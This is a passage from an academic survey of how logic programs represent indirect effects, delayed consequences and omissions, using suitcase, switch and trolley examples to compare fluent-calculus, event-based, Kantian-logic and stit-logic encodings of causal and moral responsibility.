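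Directed rules are not always sufficient if the program also minimises change. Suppose an action puts either water or wine on a table, but we have no wine. Under a directed rule, having no wine causes there to be none on the table. McCain and Turner's method yields a single result, with water on the table. They report that an earlier method by Brewka and Hertzberg, which uses such rules in a definition of minimal change, also allows a state in which we suddenly have wine.

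McCain and Turner's later *causal theories* make causation more explicit. *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* explains that their formula F ⇒ G means that if F is true, then G is caused. According to Gelfond and Lifschitz, these theories are based on the principle of universal causation, which holds that every fact in a causally possible history has a cause. Language C applies this principle to the state that results from an action. Its law for the suitcase is `caused open if up1 ∧ up2`.

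C also allows somebody to flip both latches at once, which makes a more difficult inference possible. Suppose latch 1 was down, somebody flipped both latches, and the case is still closed. Latch 2 must have been up beforehand, since otherwise both latches would now be up. With a suitable query language, Gelfond and Lifschitz can also derive that the case would have opened if the person had flipped latch 1 alone.

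### Thielscher's causal relationships

A static law says which facts go together with which others. Thielscher's *causal relationships* say which changes bring about which others. For the suitcase, one of them reads:

```
up2 causes open if up1
```

If latch 2 comes up, this causes the case to open, provided that latch 1 is up. The program uses these relationships to correct an unfinished state:

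1. It applies the direct effect and leaves everything else as it was. Both latches are now up and the case is closed, which is an impossible state.
2. It records `up2` in a list of effects so far.
3. It looks for a relationship whose cause is in the list, whose condition holds and whose result is not yet true. The relationship above qualifies, so the case opens and `open` joins the list.
4. It stops when the state satisfies the constraints.

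The list is necessary because the same unfinished state can arise in different ways. Thielscher gives the example of two electric switches connected by a spring so that they can't both be closed. If one switch is closed and we close the other, the spring should open the first. Whichever switch we close, the action first produces a state with both switches closed, and only the list shows which one we just closed.

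The programmer doesn't have to write the relationships by hand. Thielscher generates them from ordinary constraints and a list of which fluents can influence which others. The suitcase violates its constraint only if both latches are up and the case is closed. We could blame any of these three facts and correct either of the other two, which gives six possible relationships. If the programmer states that each latch can influence the case and that there are no other influences, only two remain:

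```
up1 causes open if up2
up2 causes open if up1
```

The relationship that would make latch 1 drop never arises. The programmer still has to supply the causal knowledge, but a list of influences is much shorter than a list of all possible consequences. Thielscher considers a switch shared by n circuits, each with its own second switch and lamp. Writing every indirect effect into the description of flipping the shared switch would take 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws (2,048 for ten circuits), whereas his method needs 4n relationships (40 for ten circuits).

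Thielscher proves that his method finds every new state that McCain and Turner's 1995 method finds. It can also find states that involve more change than necessary, which he considers acceptable if each change has a cause. The order in which the program applies the relationships can affect the result, and the method may find several new states or none. As with the dead turkey, finding no new state suggests that the action has an unstated precondition.

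### Immediate and delayed consequences

The suitcase opens as soon as both latches are up. Language B has no state in which both latches are up and the case is closed, and in Thielscher's method such a state is only an intermediate step in the calculation. A trolley, by contrast, takes time to reach the man on the side track, and until it does he is alive and somebody might be able to pull him away.

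In Thielscher's example, somebody flips a switch, which darkens a room. Another person then runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and activates the fire alarm. A programmer could treat all this as a single change or give the falling chair a state of its own. Thielscher suggests, as an informal guideline, that one change should cover everything that happens until someone has a chance to intervene. The light going out therefore belongs to the same change as the flip of the switch, but the falling chair should have its own state because somebody might catch it.

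The guideline is especially useful in ethics. If a program merges a delayed consequence with the action that started it, it leaves no moment at which others could have prevented the harm, so it can't represent their failure to prevent it.

Sarmiento and colleagues represent delayed consequences as triggered events, each of which takes the world from one state to the next. In the previous section's example, Hank acted while the trolley was still some way from the approach. If we add an event that rolls the trolley from the approach onto the side track and another that kills the man there, the rest of the case unfolds as follows:

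| Time | State | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trolley still far away, switch to main | Hank changes the switch and the trolley rolls onto the approach |
| 1 | Trolley on the approach, switch to side | The trolley rolls onto the side track |
| 2 | Trolley on the side track, man alive | The trolley kills the man |
| 3 | Trolley on the side track, man dead | Nothing |

A second bystander could still save the man at time 1 by pulling him off the track while the trolley rolls towards him. The conditions for his death would then no longer hold at time 2. If the programmer had included the death in the change from time 0 to time 1, this rescue would be impossible.

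### The bystander case in full

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues also derive the deaths from a chain of events, though without explicit times. They call the trolley's movements ramifications of Hank's choice. Their program represents each state as a pair of multisets, one for casualties and one for all other fluents. The symbol 1 stands for an empty multiset, so a casualty multiset of 1 means that nobody has died.

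The previous section listed what each of the trolley's four possible events consumes and produces. In the program, each event has a clause of its own. These two roll the trolley onto the main track and kill the man on the side track:

```
action(t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m, 1, downhill, t1 ∘ c0 ∘ m, 1) ← ⊤
action(t2 ∘ h2, 1, kill, t2, d) ← ⊤
```

In the other `downhill` clause, s and t2 replace m and t1. In the other `kill` clause, t1 and h1 replace t2 and h2. The two entries before the event's name are the ordinary fluents and casualties the event consumes, and the two after the name are those it produces. `kill` therefore removes a living person from the ordinary fluents and adds a `d` to the casualties.

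Each of Hank's options also has a fact that gives the state in which it begins. For doing nothing, the fact is:

```
causes(donothing, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2, 1) ← ⊤
```

The fact for `change` differs only in the name of the option and in having s instead of m.

A single recursive clause derives everything else. With descriptive names for its variables, it amounts to this:

```
causes(Option, New ∘ Rest, NewDead ∘ OtherDead) ←
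                                causes(Option, Old ∘ Rest, OldDead ∘ OtherDead)
                              ∧ action(Old, OldDead, Event, New, NewDead)
                              ∧ ¬ab(Event)
```

If Hank's option leads to a state containing `Old` and `OldDead`, an event turns these into `New` and `NewDead`, and nothing is abnormal about the event, then the option also leads to the state with `New` and `NewDead` in their place. `Rest` and `OtherDead` stand for everything else in the old state, which carries over unchanged. The clause is recursive because `causes` appears on both sides of the arrow, so the program can apply it again to each state it derives.

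The derivation for `donothing` begins with `downhill`. This event requires t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m, which the starting state contains, leaving h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2 as `Rest`. The program replaces t0 with t1 and adds `Rest` back, which gives t1 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2 with no casualties. It then applies `kill` twice. For `change`, the paper prints only the last state, but *Human Reasoning, Computational Logic, and Ethical Decision Making* (Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, 2019) also lists the intermediate one.

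| Option | Event | Other fluents | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| `donothing` | Start | t0, c0, m, h1, h1, h2 | None |
| `donothing` | `downhill` | t1, c0, m, h1, h1, h2 | None |
| `donothing` | `kill` | t1, c0, m, h1, h2 | d |
| `donothing` | `kill` | t1, c0, m, h2 | d, d |
| `change` | Start | t0, c0, s, h1, h1, h2 | None |
| `change` | `downhill` | t2, c0, s, h1, h1, h2 | None |
| `change` | `kill` | t2, c0, s, h1, h1 | d |

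If Hank does nothing, the last state still contains the man on the side track, but the trolley is on the main track and can't reach him. If Hank changes the switch, the last state contains the two people on the main track.

The program computes all seven states in rounds, starting with no information. The first round accepts the facts and the assumptions that nothing is abnormal. The second derives, for both options, that the trolley rolls. The third adds one death for each option, the fourth adds the second death for `donothing`, and the fifth adds nothing, so the computation stops.

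The resulting model includes all seven states, even the starting states, in which nobody is dead, and does not mark the final state for each option. A rule that compares casualties, such as the paper's `prefer` clause, therefore has to use only the final states.

### The fixed first argument and termination

The first argument of `causes` stays the same throughout each derivation because the recursive clause copies `Option` from the old state to the new one without adding the event's name. `downhill` and `kill` are consequences of Hank's initial choice, so every state in the chain keeps that choice as its label.

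In the original fluent calculus, as presented in Thielscher's *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing*, `causes` connects an initial state to a goal state through a plan, which is a list of actions. The recursive clause takes one action at a time from the front of the list. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues replace the list with the name of a single option. They start only from the states that Hank's few options produce, so the program doesn't have to cover every possible state.

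The label is reliable only as long as the recursive clause can't apply Hank's own actions. Deckert and colleagues do give clauses for these:

```
action(1, 1, donothing, 1, 1) ← ⊤
action(m, 1, change, s, 1) ← ⊤
```

`donothing` is an option like any other, but it consumes and produces nothing. `change` replaces m with s, wherever the trolley is. The program they run omits both clauses. If it included them and also declared that nothing was abnormal about `change`, the recursive clause could move the switch during the derivation for `donothing`, and the program would then derive that doing nothing leads to the death of the man on the side track.

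Even without this complication, the name `causes` is too strong, because it records only that a state comes after a choice. If we added an event in which an assassin shoots somebody in another town, the victim would appear among the casualties of both options, though Hank had nothing to do with the shooting.

The computation ends because the states can't grow. The largest multiset has six elements, and no event increases the number of fluents in a state. `kill`, for example, replaces a living person with a dead one. Finitely many fluents can form only finitely many multisets of at most six elements, and each round can add conclusions but never removes any, so eventually there is nothing left to add. This would be true even if the trolley went round in a circle, because returning to an earlier state adds nothing new.

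Without a limit on size, the computation may never finish. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues give this example:

```
q(1) ← ⊤
q(X ∘ a) ← q(X)
p ← ¬q(X)
```

The first two lines make q true of the empty multiset, then of a, then of a ∘ a, and so on forever. `p` is false only if q is true of every multiset, so the program would have to complete infinitely many rounds before it could determine whether `p` is true. A trolley case could have a similar problem if a depot kept releasing new trolleys. The authors think a limit is reasonable for episodes of human reasoning, which involve only a few objects.

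### Deaths as direct effects

A programmer who only wants the right number of casualties could do without all this and write the deaths into the actions:

```
change causes one_dead
donothing causes two_dead
```

Sarmiento and colleagues cite two earlier formalisations of the trolley problem that take this shortcut, by Limarga and co-authors and by Bonnemains and co-authors, and object that it can distort the moral assessment. If killing someone is an intrinsic effect of pulling the lever, then pulling the lever is intrinsically bad with respect to the right to life, much like shooting someone. This result comes entirely from how the programmer described the action. It is a particular problem for the doctrine of double effect, whose first condition requires that the act itself not be bad. Both of Hank's options would fail this condition, so the doctrine would forbid both.

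The shortcut also makes the description less general. `change causes one_dead` is false if the side track is empty, and gives the wrong number of deaths if three people are standing there. Sarmiento and colleagues make a similar point about a light switch in a house with defective wiring. Pressing the switch may start a fire, but a programmer who wrote the fire into the description of pressing a switch couldn't reuse that description for other houses. They recommend making the fire a separate event that occurs when somebody presses the switch and the circuit is defective.

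Another shortcut is to compare the state before the action with the state at the end and attribute every difference to the agent. This avoids treating the lever as intrinsically deadly, but it can attribute a death to the wrong person. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine a hitman who shoots one of the people on the tracks before the trolley changes course. The comparison would attribute this death to the person at the lever. They argue that such errors are unavoidable once several agents can act, especially if those agents can act at the same time.

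Their remedy is to give the lever an effect only on the trolley's movement and to derive the deaths from later events. The program of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues largely follows this advice in the bystander case, where Hank's choice changes the position of the switch and the trolley does the rest. For the footbridge, they write the outcome directly:

```
causes(throwdown, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ h2 ∘ h2, d) ← ⊤
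```

The heavy man is already dead in the state where this option begins. The authors then argue that the killing is intentional because it is a direct effect of the throw. But a programmer could just as well write that the throw puts him on the track, and let the `kill` event cause his death. His death would then be as indirect as that of the man on the side track, and this argument that it was intentional would fail, even though Ian's conduct would be the same.

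A programmer can likewise describe shooting as an action that kills, as in the Yale shooting problem, or as one that only sets a bullet in motion. If we apply the remedy consistently, death is not a direct effect of either shooting or pulling a lever, and the program needs another way to tell them apart. Sarmiento and colleagues accept that their remedy breaks the direct link between the agent's action and the deaths, and conclude that the program needs a separate mechanism for establishing causal relationships.

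## Representing omissions and doing nothing

If Hank stands still, a plain record of events leaves out his inaction, so the programmer has to represent it explicitly before a program can check whether it contributed to the deaths. The programmer can add doing nothing to the list of actions, negate the statement that Hank acted, or treat his omission as an event. All three representations lead to the same two deaths, but they differ in how many omissions there are and whether any of them is a cause.

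### Doing nothing as an option

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues use a *null action*, `donothing`, which takes the same place in their rules as `change`. Its closest counterpart in the original fluent calculus is the empty plan, which leaves every state unchanged.

A null action has no preconditions, so it is always available. If Hank's hands were tied, the programmer would represent this by removing `change` and leaving `donothing` as the only option. The derivation for `donothing` is the same whether Hank is free or tied, so whether he failed to do something depends on which other actions are available.

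`donothing` also stands for total inaction. If Hank shouts at the trolley instead of changing the switch, his option is `shout`, and the record doesn't represent his failure to change the switch. The program can still compare `shout` with `change` and find that one more person dies if he shouts. That comparison is enough for an agent deciding what to do, but it is less useful for explaining afterwards what Hank did wrong.

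Another problem is that `donothing` doesn't name an agent. If a second bystander, Otto, could pull people off the track, the label might mean that Hank was idle, that Otto was idle, or that both were. The programmer would need a separate option for each combination of choices, so two people with two choices each would require four options, and ten people would require 1,024.

### The negation of a doing

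Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, manages without an extra action. In Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL, `Does(a,b)` means that agent a does action b, and `¬Does(a,b)` means that a omits b. A causal law can begin with either, so we could write for Hank:

```
Causes(¬Does(hank, change), TwoDead)
```

An inference rule lets us go from `Causes(φ1, φ2)` to φ1 → φ2. If the program also contains `¬Does(hank, change)`, it can derive `TwoDead`.

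The derivation is short because the programmer has written a law that leads from Hank's inaction to the deaths in one step, without a switch or a trolley in between. The law therefore has the same faults as a description of the lever that includes the deaths. It also allows no exceptions, so if Otto stops the trolley by some other means, the program still derives that two people die. Extending the law to all agents would be worse, because the program would then derive the deaths from the inaction of somebody in another town, even if Hank had saved the two people. We could make the law conditional on nobody else intervening, but then we would have to list the possible interventions, which brings back the qualification problem. Olson offers the rule as a working definition, weaker than contemporary definitions of causation.

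An omission in FULL also does not require the agent to be able to act. `¬Does(hank, change)` is true if Hank's hands are tied, and a similar statement is true of everyone on another continent.

What FULL can do is separate a deliberate omission from a mere failure to act, by adding a purpose. It formalises Kant's principle that people should act only on rules that they could also will as universal laws. Kant calls a person's own rule of action a *maxim*. In FULL it has the form `For(φ1, φ2)`, where φ1 is something the agent does or omits and φ2 is the purpose. If Hank leaves the lever alone in order to spare the man on the side track, his maxim is:

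```
For(¬Does(hank, change), Safe(man))
```

From this the program can infer that Hank omits the action, that he wills the man's safety, and that the omission keeps the man safe. If Hank is just daydreaming, he has no such maxim, so FULL's permissions and prohibitions, which apply only to maxims, don't cover him. This leaves out much of what we call negligence, because people are often blamed for not thinking about the matter at all.

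To judge a maxim, the program imagines a world in which everyone with the same purpose behaves in the same way, and in which the agent also acts on the maxim. If this leads to a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible. One of Olson's examples is Karli, who never helps anyone because she wants time for leisure:

1. Everyone wants leisure, so if everyone with that purpose behaved as Karli does, nobody would help anybody.
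2. Nobody can live without some help from others, for instance in infancy. In willing that world, Karli wills a world in which she is not alive.
3. Her maxim includes willing leisure, and only a living person can will anything. In willing to act on it, she also wills that she is alive.

Olson concludes that Karli must help somebody. The example also shows an advantage of negated doings, because one formula, `∀x ¬Does(karli, help(x))`, covers everyone she fails to help.

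The formal conclusion is odder than Olson's English version. FULL defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. The program therefore derives that Karli must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. Kant would probably not have recognised this as the duty to help others. It results from the definition, which replaces the action with its omission but keeps the purpose the same.

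### Omissions as events

In their program, Berreby and colleagues treat omissions as a subclass of events, and they use the term *volitions* for both actions and omissions. Philosophers have long found negative events puzzling, so the program ties each omission to a particular action. For example, `omit(hank, change)` is the counterpart of `act(hank, change)`, and the program only has to describe the action.

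Nobody can omit to do something that wasn't there to be done. An omission therefore occurs only when the action is possible, no event of higher priority overtakes it and the agent doesn't perform it. In slightly shortened form, with D for the agent and X for what the agent might do, the rules for this are:

```
complete(act(D,X),T) ← every precondition of act(D,X) holds at T,
                       not occurs(omit(D,X),T-1).
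complete(omit(D,X),T) ← complete(act(D,X),T),
                        not performs(act(D,X),T),
                        not overtaken(act(D,X),T).
```

An event is *complete* when all its requirements are met. The first rule also prevents the same omission from occurring at two successive moments. Under two further rules, the omission initiates whatever the action would have ended and ends whatever the action would have initiated. For example, omitting to turn off a light initiates the fact that the light is still on.

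To apply this to Hank, we use the longer track, where the trolley starts some way from the approach. For simplicity, we assume Hank can change the switch only while the trolley is far away and the switch is at `main`. His action would end `main` and start `side`, so his omission starts `main` and ends `side`.

| Time | State | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trolley far away, switch at main | Hank omits to change the switch; the trolley rolls onto the approach |
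| 2 | Trolley on the approach, switch at main | The trolley rolls onto the main track |
| 3 | Trolley on the main track, switch at main | The trolley kills the two people |

In Berreby and colleagues' model, an event causes a fluent if the event occurs and initiates the fluent, and the fluent holds. A fluent causes an automatic event if the fluent holds and is one of the event's preconditions, and the event occurs. Hank's omission at time 1 initiates `main`, which holds at time 2 and is a precondition for the trolley's rolling onto the main track. That movement brings about a precondition of the killing. The program chains these links together and derives that Hank's omission causes the deaths.

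The switch would have stayed at main by inertia anyway. The inverted effect adds an event to which the program can attribute the switch staying there. Without that event, the program could trace the switch's position only to the initial state, for which no event is responsible.

However, a small change to the example breaks the causal chain. Suppose Hank can't reach the lever but could shout a warning, and that people who hear a warning leave the track. Shouting would start `warned`, so his silence ends it. But the killing requires only that the trolley and the two people are on the same track. Unless the programmer adds the absence of a warning to the killing's preconditions, no causal chain leads from Hank's silence to the deaths. The program derives only that his silence prevented the two people from leaving. Yet most of us would blame him as much for keeping quiet as for not pulling the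 lever.

### Omissions during other events

In their prose, Berreby and colleagues write that an omission has no effect on the current state of the world, and that its effects are causal rather than operational. The printed rules don't maintain this distinction. They use the same predicate, `effect`, for both purposes, and it feeds into the ordinary rules for what holds next, in which `neg(F)` is the negation of a fluent F:

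```
holds(F,T+1) ← occurs(E,T), effect(E,F).
holds(F,T+1) ← holds(F,T), no event at T has the effect neg(F).
```

This causes no problem when nothing else happens at the same time, because the omission only starts a fluent that already holds. But suppose a light is on, somebody could switch it off but doesn't, and the power fails at that moment. The power cut ends `on`, so the second rule no longer preserves it. However, the omission starts `on`, so by the first rule the light is on at the next moment. In these rules, ending a fluent only stops it from persisting and does not cancel a simultaneous start. The program therefore derives that the light stays on without power because somebody didn't switch it off.

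If the power cut is a single event, inertia then keeps the light on permanently. If the power cut recurs for as long as some fault lasts, the light goes out one step late, because the same omission can't occur twice in a row. The opposite case produces no error. If somebody omits to switch a light on just as a timer switches it on, the light comes on.

A second bystander creates the same problem in the trolley case. Suppose Otto also has a lever for the switch and pulls it at time 1 while Hank stands still. Otto's action starts `side` and ends `main`, but Hank's omission starts `main`, so the switch is in both positions at time 2. The trolley rolls onto both tracks and kills all three people. Otto's rescue would have worked if the programmer had used `side` as the only fluent for the switch and treated `main` as its negation.

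Berreby and colleagues warn that their inversion assumes well-defined actions, which never make true something that is already true. Hank's action meets this condition because it requires the switch to be at main. Without that requirement, omitting to change a switch that was already at side would move it back to main. But the condition concerns only the state before the omission, while the power cut and Otto's action happen at the same time as the omission.

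Applying the first of the two rules above only to events other than omissions would correct these errors. The light would go out, and Otto's lever would work. Hank's omission in the original case would still cause the deaths, because inertia keeps the switch at main and the definition of causing requires only that the omission initiates a fluent which then holds.

A different problem affects the condition that no event of higher priority overtakes the action. Suppose a safety device locks the lever at time 1 and has priority over Hank's action. If he had pulled the lever, the device would have overtaken his action, so he shouldn't count as omitting anything. But under the printed rules, an event can overtake an action only if the agent performs that action. An action that Hank doesn't perform therefore always meets the condition, and the program counts him as omitting to pull a lever that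 he couldn't have moved. All these results come from reading the printed rules, and the complete program available for download may behave differently.

### How many omissions

Suppose Hank has five actions open to him. He can change the switch, shout, phone the depot, take a photograph or walk away. The number of items that represent his inaction at a single moment depends on the encoding:

| Situation | Null action | Negated doings | Omission events |
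|---|---|---|---|
| He takes none of the five | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| He takes one of the five | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| He can't take any of them | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The column for negated doings counts only these five actions. In FULL, Hank also omits every other action he doesn't do that the language can describe.

Berreby and colleagues deliberately accept that if somebody could have done very many things, very many omissions occur. Most of these omissions have no consequences, so their number matters little. For example, taking a photograph would not have changed the switch, so no causal chain leads from its omission to the deaths. The number matters more when the omissions are alike. If five bystanders could each have changed the switch, the program finds five omissions, all of which cause the deaths.

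Omissions also accumulate over time. If the five actions stay open for ten moments and Hank never acts, the printed rules produce an omission of each action at every second moment, 25 in all. Under the same rules, an action is not complete immediately after its omission, so a bystander who freezes for one moment beside a drowning child can't jump in at the next. He has to wait one more moment, and the child may drown before then.

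The rules for generating alternative histories also fail when an agent omits several actions at once. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the program creates an alternative history for each moment at which a volition occurs and reverses the volition there. Berreby and colleagues identify these histories by time alone because they assume that only one volition is possible at a time. If Hank omits five actions at once, the five share a single alternative history, in which he performs all of them together. The program therefore can't show what would have happened if he had changed the switch and done nothing else, because in that history he also phones, shouts, takes a photograph and walks away.

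One could avoid this problem by giving each omission its own alternative. A model with a null action doesn't have the problem, because each option already represents a whole course of conduct.

### Refraining in stit logic

Philosophers who study agency have another approach, which describes choices and not events. It is called *stit* logic, from "sees to it that". At any moment several futures, or *histories*, are possible, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. Belnap and Horty (1995) developed one version in *The deliberative stit*. Roughly, an agent sees to it that p if two conditions hold:

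1. p is true in every history compatible with the agent's choice.
2. p is false in some other history through the same moment.

The second condition excludes whatever would have been true anyway, so nobody sees to it that two and two make four.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* describes a widely endorsed definition by which refraining is itself something an agent brings about. With BA for "the agent brings it about that" and RF for refraining:

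RF p = BA ¬BA p

A person refrains from bringing about p by bringing it about that he doesn't bring about p. Refraining requires more than not bringing about p. For example, nobody refrains from bringing about a truth of logic, even though nobody brings one about, because nothing anyone does affects whether it is true.

In Hank's case, let p be the statement that the switch is at side, and suppose the switch moves only if he moves it. If he pulls the lever, p is true in every remaining history, and if he doesn't, p is false. So by pulling, he sees to it that p. If he stands still, he doesn't see to it that p in any remaining history, but he does in the histories he has ruled out. Both conditions therefore hold for the statement "Hank does not see to it that p", so he sees to it that this statement is true, and he thereby refrains from seeing to it that p.

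An older definition, which the encyclopedia traces to von Wright, counts refraining as not bringing something about although one is able to. In some versions of the logic, including one by Horty from 2001, the two definitions are equivalent. With the deliberative operator, this is because whether an agent sees to it that p depends only on his choice and is the same in every history compatible with that choice. If he doesn't see to it that p, this is therefore true in all those histories, so the first condition is met. The second condition then requires another choice by which he would have seen to it that p, which means he was able to. A man with tied hands has no such choice, so he neither pulls the lever nor refrains from pulling it.

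Stit logic also distinguishes seeing to it that people die from refraining from seeing to it that they live, while the rules for omission events treat the two alike. If Hank stands still and nobody else can help, the two people die in every remaining history but would have lived if he had pulled the lever, so he sees to it that they die. If Otto might still pull them off the track, they survive in some of the remaining histories, so Hank does not see to it that they die, even in the history where Otto does nothing and they are killed. Hank still refrains from seeing to it that they live, because he could have guaranteed their survival and didn't. The rules of Berreby and colleagues derive in both cases that Hank's omission causes the deaths.

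When five actions are open to Hank, standing still is one choice, as it is with a null action, but it can involve five refrainings if each action would have guaranteed a different result. This way of counting seems to me the most natural, because we don't have to decide whether Hank did one thing or five. Stit logic does not derive what happens in each history, so a programmer would still need one of the notations from the earlier sections to show that the trolley reaches the two people.

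### Whether an absence can be a cause

Two of the three encodings treat omissions as causes, but philosophers disagree about whether an absence can be a cause. In *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, McGrath (2002) describes a case in which Barry promises Alice that he will water a plant, but he doesn't, and it dies. Most people would agree that his failure to water the plant caused its death. But Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water it either, and the plant would have lived if either man had watered it. The only apparent difference is that Barry had promised, and it is hard to see how a promise could make a causal difference. So either no omission is a cause, or far more omissions are causes than common sense allows.

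Some philosophers accept the first alternative. They argue either that causation relates only events and an omission isn't an event, or that a cause must have some physical connection with its effect, such as a transfer of energy. Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, considers a fire that spreads after Jones fails to close the fire doors. If causation is always a relation between events, his failure was not a cause of the fire. Beebee concedes that this conflicts with common sense, but replies that a theory that admits absences as causes does too, since a great many absences are not causes according to common sense. As McGrath reports her view, we mistake omissions for causes because we confuse causing an event with being part of an explanation of it. On this view, we can explain the two deaths by pointing out that Hank left the switch alone, but his doing so did not cause them.

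*Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* (2024) argues that these theories lack adequate support. It rejects arguments for them, including appeals to a simpler inventory of what exists and to the idea that physical effects have only physical causes.

David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett took the other side of the dilemma. They held that Carlos's omission is also a cause, but that we seldom have reason to mention it. McGrath objects that this explains only why people don't mention Carlos, not why Alice, if asked, would sincerely deny that he caused the plant's death.

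McGrath proposes that causation by omission involves norms. In her later formulation, an omission causes an event if the omitted act would normally have prevented it. Barry, unlike Carlos, was supposed to water the plant. Judith Thomson and others have also proposed that norms affect which absences count as causes. *Absence and Abnormality* argues against two influential versions of the idea with cases of double prevention, in which one thing stops another from preventing an outcome. For example, a trolley's brake might engage automatically unless a signal holds it off. While the trolley is running as it should, the absence of braking is normal, but it is still part of the reason the trolley keeps moving.

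Using a null action commits a modeller to very little in this dispute. In the program of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, `causes` records only what follows an option, so someone who agrees with Beebee could rename it and keep the rest of the program.

Olson acknowledges that the causal status of omissions is debated, but argues that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally, and that we cannot accept this without accepting that omissions can be causes. The second claim is open to question. In criminal law, Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, asks for a fuller explanation of why omissions should count as causes, when the law could treat them as a separate ground for holding people responsible for results. We could likewise hold a bystander responsible for the child's death because he should have prevented it, without deciding whether he caused it.

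Of the three encodings, omission events require the strongest philosophical assumptions. Berreby and colleagues don't want to support any philosophical account, but their program needs omissions to be events. McGrath finds negative events implausible, but she thinks that the most basic causes are facts and that negative facts are ordinary. Her view therefore fits `¬Does(hank, change)` better than `omit(hank, change)`, although Lewis, for one, did not accept that facts can literally be causes.

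If norms select which omissions are causes, neither of these encodings is complete. The ability condition in the 2018 rules can exclude Carlos if the programmer makes being near the plant a precondition for watering it. It doesn't exclude a guest in Alice's house who could have watered the plant but had no reason to think it was his responsibility. The programmer could add a condition such as `expected(D,X)` to the rule for omissions and supply the relevant promises and duties as facts. But in frameworks like that of Sarmiento and Bourgne, the causal model comes first and the ethical model assesses its output, so the extra condition would require putting some norms into the causal model. This need not be circular, because the fact that Barry made a promise is not itself a judgement of his conduct.

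It isn't obvious what the programmer should write for Hank. He has promised nothing and doesn't work for the railway, and Thomson came to think that he is not permitted to turn the trolley. If she is right, nobody could expect him to turn it, and a norm-based account gives little reason to count his standing still as a cause of the two deaths. A signalman whose job was to operate the same lever would be a clearer case, but the 2018 rules treat him and Hank alike.

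## Tracing an outcome to an act or an omission

A program that can derive the consequences of Hank's choice must also determine which deaths to attribute to him. If it does this by comparing the first state with the last, it can attribute somebody else's killing to him, as the hitman example showed.

Suppose the hitman imagined by Sarmiento and colleagues shoots the man on the side track before the trolley arrives, whatever Hank does:

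| | Hank does nothing | Hank changes the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Dead at the end | All three people | The man on the side track |
| Deaths attributed to Hank by comparing states | 3 | 1 |
| Deaths due to the trolley | 2 | 0 |

If Hank changes the switch, the trolley runs over a man whom a hitman has already killed. Hank saves two people and kills nobody, but the comparison still attributes one death to him. This makes no difference under a rule that selects the option with fewer deaths, because the man is dead either way. But a rule against killing would forbid Hank to change the switch because of a murder the hitman committed.

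### Four causal relations

Berreby and colleagues instead link events through their preconditions and effects. Causing, which the previous section used for Hank's omission, is one of four relations in their model. The name of the relation depends on whether the earlier event supplied or removed a precondition, and on whether the later event is a triggered event or a volition (an action or omission):

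| What the earlier event does | Later event is triggered | Later event is a volition |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a precondition | Causes | Enables |
| Removes a precondition | Prevents | Excludes |

When Hank changes the switch, he creates a precondition for the trolley to roll onto the side track, and that movement creates a precondition for killing the man there. Hank therefore causes the man's death. He also removes a precondition for the trolley to roll onto the main track, and so prevents the two people from being killed.

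Prevention is harder to establish because it involves an event that never happens. An earlier event prevents a triggered event if three conditions hold:

1. It ends a precondition of the triggered event, or of another triggered event that would have led to it.
2. All the other preconditions hold.
3. The triggered event does not occur.

The second condition ensures that an agent is not credited with preventing a harm that would not have happened anyway. For example, if the main track were empty, Hank would not have prevented any deaths by changing the switch.

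In the hitman case, the program correctly traces the man's death to the shot. If Hank sends the trolley that way and the trolley can kill only living people, the program also derives that the hitman prevented the trolley from killing the man. This is literally true, though people would not give the hitman credit for it. The relations hold between particular events, and being shot is a different event from being run over. A moral assessment also has to consider that the man died in any case.

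Another person's choice weakens the causal link. In the program, an agent's choice to perform an action has no preconditions, so no earlier event can guarantee the action. In an example from Berreby and colleagues, John tells Pat where Sam is. If Pat then harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John only enables Pat's action. John could also have enabled an omission, since Pat can only omit what he is able to do. Similarly, a donor who gives a charity money for medical supplies enables an omission if the charity never distributes any, but the donor still deserves credit for the gift.

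The program extends a causal chain through triggered events but not through choices. If John enables Pat's action and the action causes harm, it does not follow that John causes the harm. This agrees with the legal theorists Michael Moore, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. John Gardner, however, holds that anyone complicit in a wrong is also a cause of it, and Berreby and colleagues show that adding one rule is enough to implement his view.

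Without that rule, an agent's own later choices also break the causal chain. If someone buys poison and serves it a week later, serving it causes the death, and buying it only enables him to serve it. A program that checks only for causes of death would not flag the purchase.

### Four tests over alternative scenarios

These relations show how an outcome came about, but not whether it would have come about anyway. Berreby and colleagues therefore test each link against other scenarios with the same history up to the volition in question. Generating all of them can be expensive, so the program tests only pairs of events that it has already linked. The cases in the table are theirs, slightly shortened:

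| Test | When the link passes | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual validity | The outcome disappears if we reverse the volition and keep every other choice that is still possible | A state refuses a man asylum and he kills himself; he would not have done so if it had granted him asylum |
| Cruciality | No scenario without the volition has the outcome | Only a man's doctor could have noticed his drug use and stopped it early |
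| Extrinsic necessity | Every scenario without the volition has the outcome | Someone picks up money from the floor; if he hadn't, somebody else would have, and the owner would never have got it back |
| Elicited necessity | Every scenario with the volition has the outcome | A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in and turn it off, and a fire starts |

Extrinsic necessity tends to reduce an agent's responsibility, and the other three properties tend to increase it. If Hank changes the switch and nobody else can intervene, his action has all the properties except extrinsic necessity. If Otto could still pull the man off the side track, the action also lacks elicited necessity, even if Otto does nothing. Berreby and colleagues make a similar point about a cook who expects the next baker to turn off the oven.

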